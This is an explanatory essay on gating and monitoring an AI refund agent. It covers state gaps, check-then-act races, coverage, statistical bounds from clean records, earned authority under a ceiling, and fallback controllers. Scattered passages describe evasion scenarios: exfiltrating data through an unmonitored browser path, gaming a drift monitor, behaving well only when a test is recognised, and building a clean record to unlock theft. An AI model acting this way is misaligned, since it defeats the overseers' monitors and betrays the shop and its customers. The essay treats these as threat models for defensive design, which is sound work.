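A gate with the right rules can still approve the wrong refund if its facts are incomplete. Suppose the fraud team flags accounts in its own case system, and the shop's monitor reads a list that is updated from that system once an hour. An investigator flags account 4471 at 11:40. At 11:50 the agent proposes to refund $120 to the account, and the monitor checks the proposal against the 11:00 list. The list loads properly and doesn't contain 4471, so the verdict is "compliant". But the payment breaks the manager's third rule, which forbids refunds to any account that the fraud team has flagged.

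### Two refunds that look the same

Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, proves a general result about such cases. He also designed the Agent Control Protocol, an authorisation system that his papers recommend. The result concerns *attestation*, which is cryptographic evidence that a computer is running the approved software on authentic data. Write Sᵣ for everything that bears on whether an action is valid at a given moment, and Sₚ for the part that the system can prove. The *state gap* is the remainder:

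δ = Sᵣ \ Sₚ

The system applies a rule G to Sₚ, but whether the action is valid is a function F of Sᵣ. Fernandez's theorem is that if Sₚ is only a part of Sᵣ, the system can't guarantee that every action it allows is valid. To prove this, he takes a state in which G allows the action, picks an item in Sᵣ that is missing from Sₚ, and gives it a value that makes the action invalid. G doesn't take that item as input, so it still allows the action.

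Two versions of the 11:50 refund show how this works in the shop.

| | Refund A | Refund B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $120 to account 4471 | $120 to account 4471 |
| Paid out so far today | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| Fraud list of 11:00 | 4471 absent | 4471 absent |
| Fraud team's case system | No flag | Flag since 11:40 |
| Does the refund comply? | Yes | No |

The monitor reads only the first three rows, which are identical for both refunds. Any rule that uses only those rows must allow both refunds or neither. Signing the list doesn't help, because the list is authentic in both cases. Calling the component an authoriser instead of a monitor doesn't help either. Meyman's decision over policy, context and action has the same limit if the context contains the 11:00 list, and so does McCann's boundary. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer either of them to a gating monitor. On Bollig's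 definition, the correct verdict on both refunds is "undecided". A verdict of "compliant" depends on the assumption that the list is current.

The proof also requires validity to depend on something the system doesn't observe, a condition Fernandez states in an appendix. The manager can remove that dependence by rewording her rule to forbid refunds to accounts "on the most recent hourly list". Both refunds then comply, and the monitor has every fact the rule mentions, but a suspected fraudster still gets $120. A gate can fully check a rule about the shop's records, but a rule about the world may depend on facts that haven't been recorded yet.

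The theorem also doesn't show how often a refund like B will occur, because its proof is a single constructed case with no probability attached. Suppose one refund in 20,000 goes to an account whose flag hasn't reached the list. A shop that pays 1,000 refunds a month would make this mistake about once in 20 months and lose at most $200 each time. The manager might accept that, or have the list updated every minute. Fernandez shows in a corollary that extra sources of facts shrink the gap without eliminating it, which may be enough for the manager.

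### Halting when a required fact is missing

In Fernandez's proposal, a gate assembles three things before each action: the facts it can prove, the assumptions the system's designers have declared, and an acknowledgement of what remains unobserved. It uses these to determine whether it can establish permission for the requested class of action. It may allow the whole class, allow a narrower one, refuse, or return "undefined" because a required fact is missing, which also blocks the action. The gate never relies on an earlier permit.

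A follow-up paper, *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026), distinguishes denying an action from halting it. For example, the gate denies a payment when the available facts show that it is above the limit. If the gate lacks the information to assess the recipient's risk, it halts the payment, looks for that information and tries again. This distinction is useful for the shop's customers, who should be told whether a request has been refused, like one for $900, or is only delayed, like a refund waiting for the fraud list.

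Neither outcome stops refund B. The gate has the fraud list it requires, and 4471 isn't on it, so no required fact is missing. The shop could add "the case system holds no flag" to the required facts. If the gate can read the case system, this closes the gap for this one fact. If it can't, the fact is always unknown and the gate halts every refund indefinitely. Fernandez regards such permanent halting as a feature because it reveals that the system lacks the instruments its policy needs, but a customer with a cracked mixer would still be left without a refund.

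The shop's remaining option is to declare an assumption, such as "the fraud team has flagged no account since the last update". The gate then pays refund B just as the simpler monitor did, but the authorisation record includes the assumption. I think this is the most useful part of the proposal, because an auditor can find the assumption and the manager can decide whether to accept it. However, the guarantee now holds only if the assumption is true. Fernandez says in the follow-up that his model doesn't guarantee a complete list of required facts or a correct standard of authority.

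He also weakens the rule about unknown facts. In the first paper, he says that his gate needs no threshold, unlike systems that halt when uncertainty passes one. The follow-up introduces a threshold. In its worked example, the limit is 0.2, so the gate accepts a risk indicator with an uncertainty of 0.1 and halts at 0.35. But an indicator with an uncertainty of 0.1 can still be wrong, and the gate will then allow an invalid action.

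### A simulation in which the gate makes no mistakes

Fernandez tested the model on synthetic data, with 100,000 steps at each level of coverage (the share of the relevant state that a system can prove). The simulated state has five parts: identity, behaviour, regulatory compliance, context and "emergent factors". Of the changes that the simulation introduces between approval and execution, 30 percent are directly observable, 25 percent arrive too late, 25 percent are hidden in the emergent factors, and 20 percent are ambiguous signals about behaviour.

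He compared his gate with plain attestation and with attestation plus an *oracle*, an outside source that signs additional facts. The results below are for 10 percent coverage.

| System | Executed actions that were invalid | Invalid actions halted | Valid actions halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 42.3% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| Attestation with an oracle | 39.3% | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| Fernandez's gate | 0% | 100% | 0% |

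In the last row, the gate halted every invalid action and no valid one, although 90 percent of the state could not be proved. This is surprising because a gate that is supposed to halt whenever a required fact is unknown should have halted many valid actions at that level. And if some valid and invalid actions look alike, as his theorem supposes, no gate limited to the observed facts could have told them apart perfectly.

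The set-up explains the result. Fernandez's pseudocode for the gate requires identity, behaviour, compliance and context, and doesn't use the emergent factors. He says the gate wrongly halted no actions because its rule is "precisely scoped" to the components that determine real authority. So either the hidden changes can't make an action invalid in this simulation, or the gate has information that the other systems lack.

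Even when the other two systems could observe everything, 23.3 percent of the actions they executed counted as invalid, because they let actions through when a component was undefined and the scoring treated those actions as mistakes. This also suggests that the scoring standard is the gate's own rule, in which case a perfect score follows from the definitions. The simulation does illustrate the value of failing closed, if one agrees that acting on an unknown fact is always a mistake. Fernandez acknowledges that the data are idealised, and expects a real gate with a broader rule to halt some valid actions.

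Fernandez's hypothetical case study has a similar problem. An agent has approval to transfer $10,000, but before the payment, an anomaly appears in a parallel session and a regulator issues an alert. If the attested facts don't include these signals, the attestation system makes the payment. Fernandez's gate stops it because the gate observes the conflicting signals. A fair comparison would give both systems the same information.

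### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor can also miss entire actions. McCann calculated that a monitor covering 99 percent of the paths has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 100 independent actions.

"Uncovered" means only that the monitor didn't receive the action. If a colleague pays for a broken mixer through the payment service's administration page, the monitor misses the payment, but the refund may satisfy all three rules. To get the chance of an uncovered *violation*, we also need the share v of uncovered actions that break the policy. The chance of at least one in n actions is then

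1 − (1 − 0.01v)ⁿ

and it depends heavily on v.

| Share of uncovered actions that break the policy | Chance of at least one in 100 actions | In 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| All of them | 63% | 99.996% |

McCann's figures are those in the last row, so they equal the risk of an uncovered violation only if every uncovered action is a violation. We can't infer v from the coverage figure, and v might be tiny for an agent that uses an odd path by accident.

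But McCann also gives an example in which v could be high. An agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks only its emails for sensitive information. The agent puts data from the database into a web address and opens it in the browser, which sends the data out unchecked. An agent that has had an email blocked, or an attacker who is steering it, has a reason to try the browser next. Violations would then be concentrated on the uncovered path. The manager would learn more from finding out which paths bypass her gate, and what someone could do with them, than from a coverage percentage.

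### What a run of permits leaves out

Even if the gate covers every action and has every fact its rules mention, its verdicts may not show whether the agent is behaving as the manager expected. During a trial in December, the agent settled 70 percent of complaints by sending a replacement and 30 percent by paying money, and the manager put it into regular service expecting that split to continue. By March it pays money in 80 percent of cases. Each payment satisfies the three rules, so the gate's record for both months contains only permits.

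Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, states this as a theorem. Let A₀ be the set of traces that the owner accepted when she admitted the agent. Let g(τ) be 1 if trace τ contains a violation that the gate detects, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose τ₁ lies in A₀, τ₂ lies outside it, and

g(τ₁) = g(τ₂) = 0

Any procedure that receives only g must treat the two traces alike, so it can't identify A₀. The argument about refunds A and B has the same form, except that the gate was missing a fact in that case, and here someone reading the gate's output can't see the actions behind it.

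In his simulated example, an agent chooses among six tools for 300 steps. Between the first 50 steps and the last 50, its use of the two safest tools falls from 72 to 26 percent of steps, while its use of the two moderately risky tools rises from 20 to 70 percent. The gate reports no violation in either period, but it couldn't have reported a forbidden tool because the two tools it forbids aren't among the six. Fernandez designed the scenarios so that the gate would report no violation, so the result illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence about how often real gates miss such changes.

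The theorem as he states it requires only that A₀ contain some traces and exclude others. This isn't enough, because if the manager admitted exactly the behaviour that satisfies her rules, g would identify A₀ perfectly. The proof also assumes that A₀ limits a whole trace in some way that the rules for single actions don't, for example by limiting the proportion of complaints settled with money.

The theorem also assumes that the gate evaluates each action separately. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of works this way, but even a daily limit requires the gate to keep a record of earlier refunds. The manager could use the same kind of record to address her concern about replacements. After the fiftieth complaint of a month, the gate might block any payment that would bring the share of complaints settled with money above 40 percent.

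She can only do this for patterns that she has thought of. A change that no rule mentions won't appear in the verdicts, however reliable they are, so authorising every action is no substitute for watching the trace, which does contain the change. Fernandez's own monitor records how often the agent uses each tool in its first 50 steps and compares later behaviour with that fixed snapshot. It also accounts for how risky the tools are and how much the agent delegates. In the tool example, the shift began at step 50 and the monitor's score passed the alarm threshold at step 256. The score of a rival detector, which compared the agent with its own history, peaked at step 261 and then fell as the new behaviour became part of the baseline.

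Fernandez concedes that an agent that knows how the monitor calculates its score might evade the monitor. It could keep the proportion of refunds steady while changing who receives them. An alarm does not make the March refunds unauthorised, because the manager's rules permitted each one. The alarm gives her a reason to look at those refunds and perhaps to change the rules.

The theorem does not prove that every monitor with limited memory and a local view misses part of the state that matters, although Fernandez cites it as proof of this in his later paper on reconstructive authority. A gate's permits can be uninformative about a trace even if the gate observed every relevant fact. It is therefore still an assumption that a state gap always exists, although a plausible one for anything as untidy as a shop.

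### A flag between the check and the payment

Now suppose the fraud list is always current, so that a new flag reaches the monitor immediately. A correct verdict can still be out of date by the time the money moves. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a sequence that defeats any check made as a separate step. In the shop it might run as follows:

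1. At 12:00:00 the gate finds that account 4471 is clean and records a permit.
2. At 12:00:01 the fraud team flags the account.
3. At 12:00:02 the payment service accepts the instruction on the strength of the recorded permit.

The gate worked correctly at the first step, and a more detailed policy would have produced the same result. A second check at 12:00:01 might run just before the flag appears and miss it. Checking immediately before payment shortens the gap, but the last check and the payment are still separate steps, and the flag can appear between them.

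Fernandez proves that every system with separate steps has such a sequence if something that matters to the decision can change and the gate can't prevent, delay or foresee the change. Like the theorem about the state gap, this result establishes that a bad case is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes to an account that the fraud team flags at a random moment in the following 24 hours. The chance that the flag falls within a two-second gap is about one in 43 million per refund.

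If the gate passes the refund to the manager and the payment goes out two hours after the check, the chance rises to one in 12,000. Human approval tends to lengthen the gap between check and payment. Fernandez proves that sending a case to a supervisor doesn't remove the problem, because the supervisor's decision and the payment are still separate steps, and conditions may change between them.

These figures also assume random timing, but an attacker can choose when to act. A customer might open two conversations with the agent and claim a refund for the same mixer in both at once, hoping that each check finishes before either refund appears in the records.

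Agents create many openings of this sort, because they read something, think about it and then act. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office systems. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something read earlier, such as an inbox or a calendar, not having changed. These were opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes a study that found exploitable gaps in ten open-source browser agents. The gaps arise because a web page can change after an agent has planned its next click.

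Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with the language model GPT-4o. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced. Fusing two tool calls into one cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer reasoned in between. Together, the three defences reduced the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent. Both percentages are far below the 56 in 66 that the researchers found by hand, perhaps because they reflect only what the detector caught. Although the paper describes the fused calls as atomic, 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another computer to change a record.

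### Making the check and the payment one step

Fernandez's remedy is to make the decision and its effect a single indivisible step. If s is the current state and a the candidate action, one function returns both the decision d and the new state s′:

F(s, a) = (d, s′)

and nothing else can happen while it does so. The shop could approximate this by keeping the fraud list, the day's total and customers' store-credit balances in one database. A refund paid as store credit would then be a single transaction. The database would read the list and the total, apply the rules and credit the customer, while blocking any conflicting change until it had finished. A new flag would take effect either before the transaction, in which case the gate refuses, or after it, when the refund has already gone through in compliance with the policy. The same arrangement prevents two simultaneous refunds from both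 relying on an old total.

Another method allows other changes but detects them. The gate records that it used version 118 of the list, and the database completes the refund only if the current version is still 118. If the fraud team has published version 119 in the meantime, the gate starts again.

Fernandez counts locks and transactions as ways of building an atomic system, not as exceptions to his theorem. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to monitoring than it may seem, because a gating monitor inside the transaction meets his condition. He classifies policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar as split systems in their usual form, because they return a decision for another program to act on, and he classifies his own protocol as atomic. But he accepts that a policy engine can supply the decision within an atomic layer. The classification depends on whether anything can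 change between the decision and the commit point.

Designers can easily leave such an opening by accident. In the pseudocode for Fernandez's follow-up on reconstructive authority, the gate observes the state once, decides, checks that same observation for signs of change, and then executes the action. He says that the decision and the execution belong to one atomic unit, but the pseudocode contains no lock or transaction to enforce this.

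An indivisible step also guarantees only that the policy holds when the transaction commits. If the fraud team flags the account a second later, the money has still gone to someone the team suspects. Only a faster investigation could have prevented the payment.

For an ordinary refund to a bank account, the commit point lies with the payment service, which another company runs on its own computers. The shop's database can check the rules and record "send $120" in one step, but that step can't include the service accepting the instruction, and a flag may arrive in between. Fernandez discusses a similar split in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Its gate can check a new object and save it more or less as one step, but the check may also depend on a quota shared with other objects, and another process can change that quota in the meantime. He calls such systems *partially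 atomic*. They give a full guarantee for rules that depend only on the state inside the step.

The check and the action cannot be performed together when one system holds the facts, another carries out the action, and neither lets the other lock its records or attach a condition to the action. Some services do allow conditions. If the payment service kept a copy of the shop's fraud list and accepted the instruction "pay only if this account is not on the list", it could perform the check and the payment together. The fraud team would then have to enter its flags directly in that copy, or the service could pay a flagged account before the flag reached it.

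Without such a service, the manager can shorten the delay and narrow her rule so that a flag stops every refund the shop has not yet sent. The gate can enforce this rule in a single transaction, because the shop controls both the list and the sending. A refund already on its way to the payment service would still go through, so she would have to decide whether to accept a few seconds of exposure, at up to $200 a refund.

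## Inferring permission from a record of past behaviour

If the agent has paid thousands of refunds without breaking a rule, the finance manager might hope to let it pay the next one unchecked, as she would with a clerk who had worked for her for years. Whether this is reasonable depends first on how low a violation rate she can establish from a clean record.

### What 3,000 clean refunds establish

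Suppose the agent has paid 3,000 refunds and an audit of all of them found no violation. Assume for now that each refund had the same chance p of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The chance that all n refunds comply is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual convention, we rule out any p that would have given such a clean record a chance of less than 5 percent. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

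p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 refunds, this 95 percent upper bound is about 0.1 percent, or one violation per 1,000 refunds. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in the agent's next 1,000 refunds would be about 63 percent.

| Clean refunds so far | Upper bound on the violation rate | Chance of a violation in the next 1,000, at that rate |
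|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The 63 percent assumes a true rate of 0.1 percent, so it is not a forecast. The true rate may be zero, which would have produced an equally clean record. The manager has learned only that 3,000 clean refunds don't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent.

This bound may be enough for refunds. No payment exceeds $200, so one bad refund in 1,000 would cost the shop at most 20 cents per refund on average, which is probably less than paying someone to check each one. The same bound would be alarming for an agent that could delete the customer database. The manager therefore has to combine the rate with the harm a violation would do, which the record doesn't contain.

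### When no feasible test is long enough

Where a single failure can kill people, engineers want much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once should still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

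Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They begin with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate, and update that observer's beliefs after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give the program a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean refunds there is a 75 percent chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The 25 percent chance of at least one bad refund is lower than the 63 percent in the table because it averages over all the rates of bad refunds the agent might have, while the table uses the highest rate consistent with the record.

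Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics can't make up for the lack of evidence. Repairing each fault as it appears isn't enough either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but accepts that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

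Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their aircraft requirement falls to 1.32 years. This exception was of little use to them because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A refund agent, however, acts slowly enough to benefit. The shop would need about 3 million clean simulated refunds to bring the upper bound down to one violation in a million. If each simulation took five seconds, 100 computers could run them all in less than two days.

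Somebody would still have to judge 3 million decisions. A program could check the amounts, the daily totals and the fraud list, but the shop could run the same program on every real refund before paying it, and would then hardly need the agent's record. A record is more useful for questions that the program can't decide, such as whether the customer dropped the mixer, but those are also the questions that take people longest to judge in a test.

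### Adding evidence from outside the record

If a record alone can't establish a very low rate, the manager may have other grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle. But they calculate that an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must practically have believed it before the testing, on those other grounds.

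*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use such beliefs without claiming more precision than the evidence supports. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Here the assessor specifies only the probabilities she can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for finding that conclusion.

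Suppose the manager has confidence q that the agent's violation rate is at most y, and no view on how the remaining probability is distributed. After k clean refunds, the lowest possible probability that the next m will also be clean is the minimum of

[q(1 − x₁)^(k+m) + (1 − q)(1 − x₂)^(k+m)] / [q(1 − x₁)^k + (1 − q)(1 − x₂)^k]

where x₁ can be any rate up to y and x₂ any rate above it. Take y as one in 100,000, k as 3,000 and m as 1,000.

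| Her confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Worst case for the next 1,000, with no record | Worst case after 3,000 clean refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 72% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 91% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 98% |

The clean record helps at every level of confidence. In the bottom row, the worst remaining case is an agent that breaks a rule about three times in 10,000 refunds. It would have had a 40 percent chance of producing the clean record, and it could still easily break a rule in the next 1,000 refunds. This is the worst case because an agent with a much higher rate would probably have broken a rule already, and one with a much lower rate would do less damage.

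The result depends on whether the manager can justify her initial confidence. She might cite the supplier's ten earlier agents, all of which met the same standard. If she starts out knowing nothing about the supplier, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next agent will also meet the standard, where n is the number of earlier successes. For ten agents, this is 11/12, or about 92 percent. But this assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones and that the supplier knows the old ones met the standard. By the zero-failure bound, establishing a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 refunds without a failure for each of the ten agents.

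Salako and Muhammad also warn that the most pessimistic assumptions for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another. The 98 percent rests on assumptions chosen for the next 1,000 refunds, so the manager can't reuse it for a different claim and still call it cautious. If her initial beliefs are wrong, the result may be "dangerously optimistic" (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

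Another response is to avoid needing such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Designers must rely on separate protective systems for any further reduction in risk, and a monitor can be one of these.

### What the calculation takes for granted

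All these figures assume that refunds are independent. Suppose the 3,000 refunds came from 300 faulty batches of mixers, with ten near-identical claims per batch, and the agent always decides claims from the same batch the same way. The shop then has only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. Earlier work that Salako and Muhammad cite found that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

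The audit must also find the violations. If it detects only a share d of them, the rate at which violations come to light is d × p, and the bound on the true rate becomes

p ≤ 3/(d × n)

If an audit catches only one violation in ten, the manager's upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If some kind of violation leaves no sign in the records, its detection rate d is zero, and no number of clean refunds can put an upper bound on how often it occurs.

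For a past record to justify permission, conditions must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another one. A refund agent's environment includes people who want refunds they aren't owed. If a fraudster discovers that the agent always believes a claim written in the style of a lawyer's letter, she will send many such claims. The earlier reliability figure came from customers who weren't looking for a weakness, so it doesn't predict how reliable the agent will be once someone has found one.

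A good record also supports permission only if the agent itself stays the same. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault of unknown severity, and that only another long run without failure seems able to establish confidence in the repair. AI agents change more often than such software, and less visibly. Zhang and Zhang list changes of model, instructions, memory, tools, subagents and working phase, any of which may make an old permission out of date. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it may keep the same components, but its mistakes now reach the public. If the shop's supplier replaces the language model, the 3,000 refunds are the record of a different agent.

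The last assumption is that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model that can distinguish a test from real use has *evaluation awareness*. Current models can sometimes make this distinction, though how well they do so varies with the model and the test. The ability does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. But suppose an agent complies whenever it recognises a trial and breaks rules at a rate q when it believes that the customers are real. If it mistakes a trial for real use a share e of the time, violations appear in the trial at the rate e × q, and n clean refunds give only

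q ≤ 3/(e × n)

If an agent handles 3,000 simulated refunds and mistakes a simulated refund for a real one 5 percent of the time, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour with real customers is 2 percent, twenty times the original figure of 0.1 percent. If it never makes that mistake, a treacherous agent will behave exactly like a well-behaved one in the trial, and a longer trial can't tell them apart.

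Records of real refunds don't have this weakness, provided that the audit can find violations in them. The agent might still behave better when it expects an audit. The manager can prevent this by choosing at random which refunds to audit after the agent has paid them, so that the agent can't know in advance which ones will be checked. Auditing a random 3,000 of the agent's real refunds therefore gives better evidence than auditing 3,000 simulated ones, although the shop bears the cost of any violation.

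### Actions that the record doesn't contain

Suppose the manager now wants the agent to compensate customers with store vouchers, which it has never issued. The shop's checkout might accept each voucher only once, or a fault might let customers use the same voucher repeatedly. The agent's 3,000 refunds would look the same in either case, so she can't tell from the record whether the fault exists.

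*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that observations alone can fail to determine an action's effect for two reasons, the first being that nobody in the data ever took the action. Setting aside half the records to test predictions made from the other half doesn't help, because the action is missing from both halves. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes situations that haven't come up yet from those that can't come up under current operations. For example, if current operations never issue vouchers, the held-out records may contain a rare kind of refund but not a voucher.

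The second reason is that a hidden cause can influence both the choice of action and the result. Suppose the shop's staff used to pay half of all claims at once and the other half after a week, and every customer who waited went on to make a second claim. The staff paid at once whenever a customer sounded honest on the telephone, but nobody recorded that impression. The manager, deciding whether the agent should pay everybody at once, can't tell from the record whether waiting makes people claim twice or whether dishonest customers claim twice however fast the shop pays.

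| | If dishonesty causes second claims | If waiting causes second claims |
|---|---|---|
| Records of customers paid at once | None claimed again | None claimed again |
| Records of customers who waited | All claimed again | All claimed again |
| Result if the agent pays everybody at once | Half claim again | Nobody claims again |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, so a million such records would leave the manager as uncertain as a hundred.

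Zhike Zhang (2026), in *The Structural Failure of Passive Observation and Recovery by Source-Independent Action*, proves a general result of this kind for finite settings. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle, by which two different things must share a summary if there are fewer possible summaries than things to summarise. Zhang shows that, under a further condition on the summary, there are two environments that look identical to an observer but respond differently to an intervention. Any strategy based only on observation will fail on this pair, whatever the sample size.

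Researchers on causation distinguish three levels of knowledge. Observational knowledge covers what tends to accompany what, interventional knowledge covers what happens if we act, and counterfactual knowledge covers what would have happened if we had acted differently. The causal hierarchy theorem states that in almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", complete knowledge of one level doesn't determine the answers at the next. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for decision problems in which the learner doesn't see the full state of the system.

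These theorems show that observations don't determine the effects of actions *in general*, but they can in particular cases. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, gives conditions under which logged data identify an action's effect. The main ones are that the agent took the action in comparable situations and that no unrecorded factor influenced both its choice and the outcome. A software agent may meet the second condition better than the shop's staff did. If the shop logs everything the agent reads, and the rest of its choice comes from random sampling inside the language model, then nothing like the staff's unrecorded telephone impressions affects that choice. The log could then show what happens when the agent pays at once, but not what happens when it issues vouchers.

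For vouchers, the manager needs an experiment. Zhike Zhang's other results describe when an experiment is informative. If the action is chosen independently of the hidden state, such as by a coin toss for each customer, the experimenter can learn the action's effect from the outcomes, provided that how the action is chosen doesn't affect how outcomes arise. If the choice depends on the hidden state, as it did when the staff went by how a customer sounded, the experimenter will be misled in some possible environments. In the example of second claims, tossing a coin would give the manager the answer within a few dozen customers.

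Experiments can also be far more efficient than observation. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which passive data contain no information about the hidden causal structure. For a system of size ten, ten well-chosen interventions are enough to work out exactly what each single intervention would do, while a learner with unlimited observations has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting this right. The family is artificial, but it shows that a short trial of vouchers could be more informative than years of refund records.

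Someone has to let the agent start the trial before the record contains any vouchers, so the record can't justify that decision. The manager can make the decision easier by limiting what the trial could cost, for example by allowing twenty $10 vouchers and having the checkout stop accepting them once customers have used $200 worth.

### Earning authority below a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (neither of them Zhike Zhang) turn this kind of limit into a general scheme. Below the user's fixed ceiling B, the agent's active authority may shrink at any time, but may grow only if the grant's conditions on evidence are met. Whatever authority the system proposes at time t, the monitor allows only the part that lies below the ceiling:

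Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

Only a new grant from the user can raise B. In the shop, the manager might set the ceiling at $200 a refund and start the agent's limit at $50. The limit rises to $100 after 1,000 clean refunds and to $200 after 3,000, but further clean refunds cannot raise it above $200.

The grant also lists the changes to the agent or its task that can happen without suspending it. Zhang and Zhang call this list the *transition envelope*. The manager might allow new price lists but not a new language model. If the supplier switches the model, the monitor suspends the grant before the next refund, even a $5 one. The ceiling wouldn't trigger a suspension if the new model's refunds were all small. Suspending the grant prevents the old model's record from being used to authorise the new model, as long as the monitor learns of the switch. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a provider may change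 a model without telling anyone.

In its detailed form, their theorem about the ceiling needs more than complete mediation and a tamper-proof monitor. It also assumes that:

- the monitor never underestimates what the agent can do;
- an agent that delegates work passes on no more authority than it has;
- each action relies on one grant alone, so the agent can't combine two narrow permissions into a wider one.

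Zhang and Zhang prove that the theorem fails if the monitor underestimates the agent. In their example, a coding agent has permission to run tests on its own computer. The surrounding software then loads a tool with network access without notifying the monitor. The agent runs its tests in a way that sends the output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run tests, which the grant permits, and approves it each time.

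The theorem does not depend on the agent's record. Zhang and Zhang state that if the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the ceiling is the only guarantee against a hostile agent. An agent that wants to steal can pay 3,000 honest refunds and then use its new limit of $200. For security purposes, the manager therefore authorised refunds of $200 on the first day. The lower starting limit still makes the system more reliable, though not secure, by reducing the damage from honest mistakes while the agent is new.

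A guarantee below the ceiling requires at least one condition outside the agent's control. Before the limit rises to $200, the manager could require her own signature or an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. Until that condition is met, the agent can't reach the higher limit by behaving well. Her signature helps only if she has independent grounds for giving it. If she signs automatically after 3,000 clean refunds, the agent can get the signature by behaving well.

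Zhang and Zhang use the same reasoning against schemes in which an agent can earn permission to work without any limit. Such a scheme guarantees only what holds at the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct, whatever stage it is at now. They also observe that earned authority tends to accumulate, since past evidence doesn't expire. They suggest withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while, though the agent can earn them again.

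They state substantial limits. They have taken no measurements, so nobody knows how often changes in agents make permissions out of date, or how often their scheme would interrupt useful work. They offer no method for choosing the ceiling, which guarantees little if it is high and keeps stopping the agent if it is low. The principal open problem of their model, they say, is that several permitted changes may together open a path that none of them opens alone. The theorem covers separate effects but not the flow of information between them, so an agent with permission to read a secret and send messages might still leak the secret.

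Raising the limit in steps from $50 to $200 poses a further difficulty, because the first 1,000 refunds were all for $50 or less and contain no evidence about larger ones. Fraudsters who ignored an agent that paid $50 may target it when it pays $100. Each time the manager raises the limit, she therefore permits something without a record of it, as with the first voucher. This is tolerable because the ceiling caps each loss at $200, and her daily limit caps the total at $5,000. She should set both figures assuming that the agent may one day reach them.

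## Standing permission that rests on a monitor and a fallback

The finance manager can tolerate mistakes because each one costs at most $200. The harm from a car hitting a wall at full speed can't be capped that way, so no one would let an unproven program drive on that basis. Engineers do let unproven programs control vehicles and medical devices for long periods without approving each command, but they keep a simpler, trusted controller in reserve and make sure it can take over in time.

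### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this design the *Simplex architecture*, and the wider family of methods *runtime assurance*. The complex controller performs well, but nobody can verify it, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The safety controller is cruder but simple enough to prove correct. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch gives the safety controller control when the machine nears an unsafe state. *S3A* (2012), which describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

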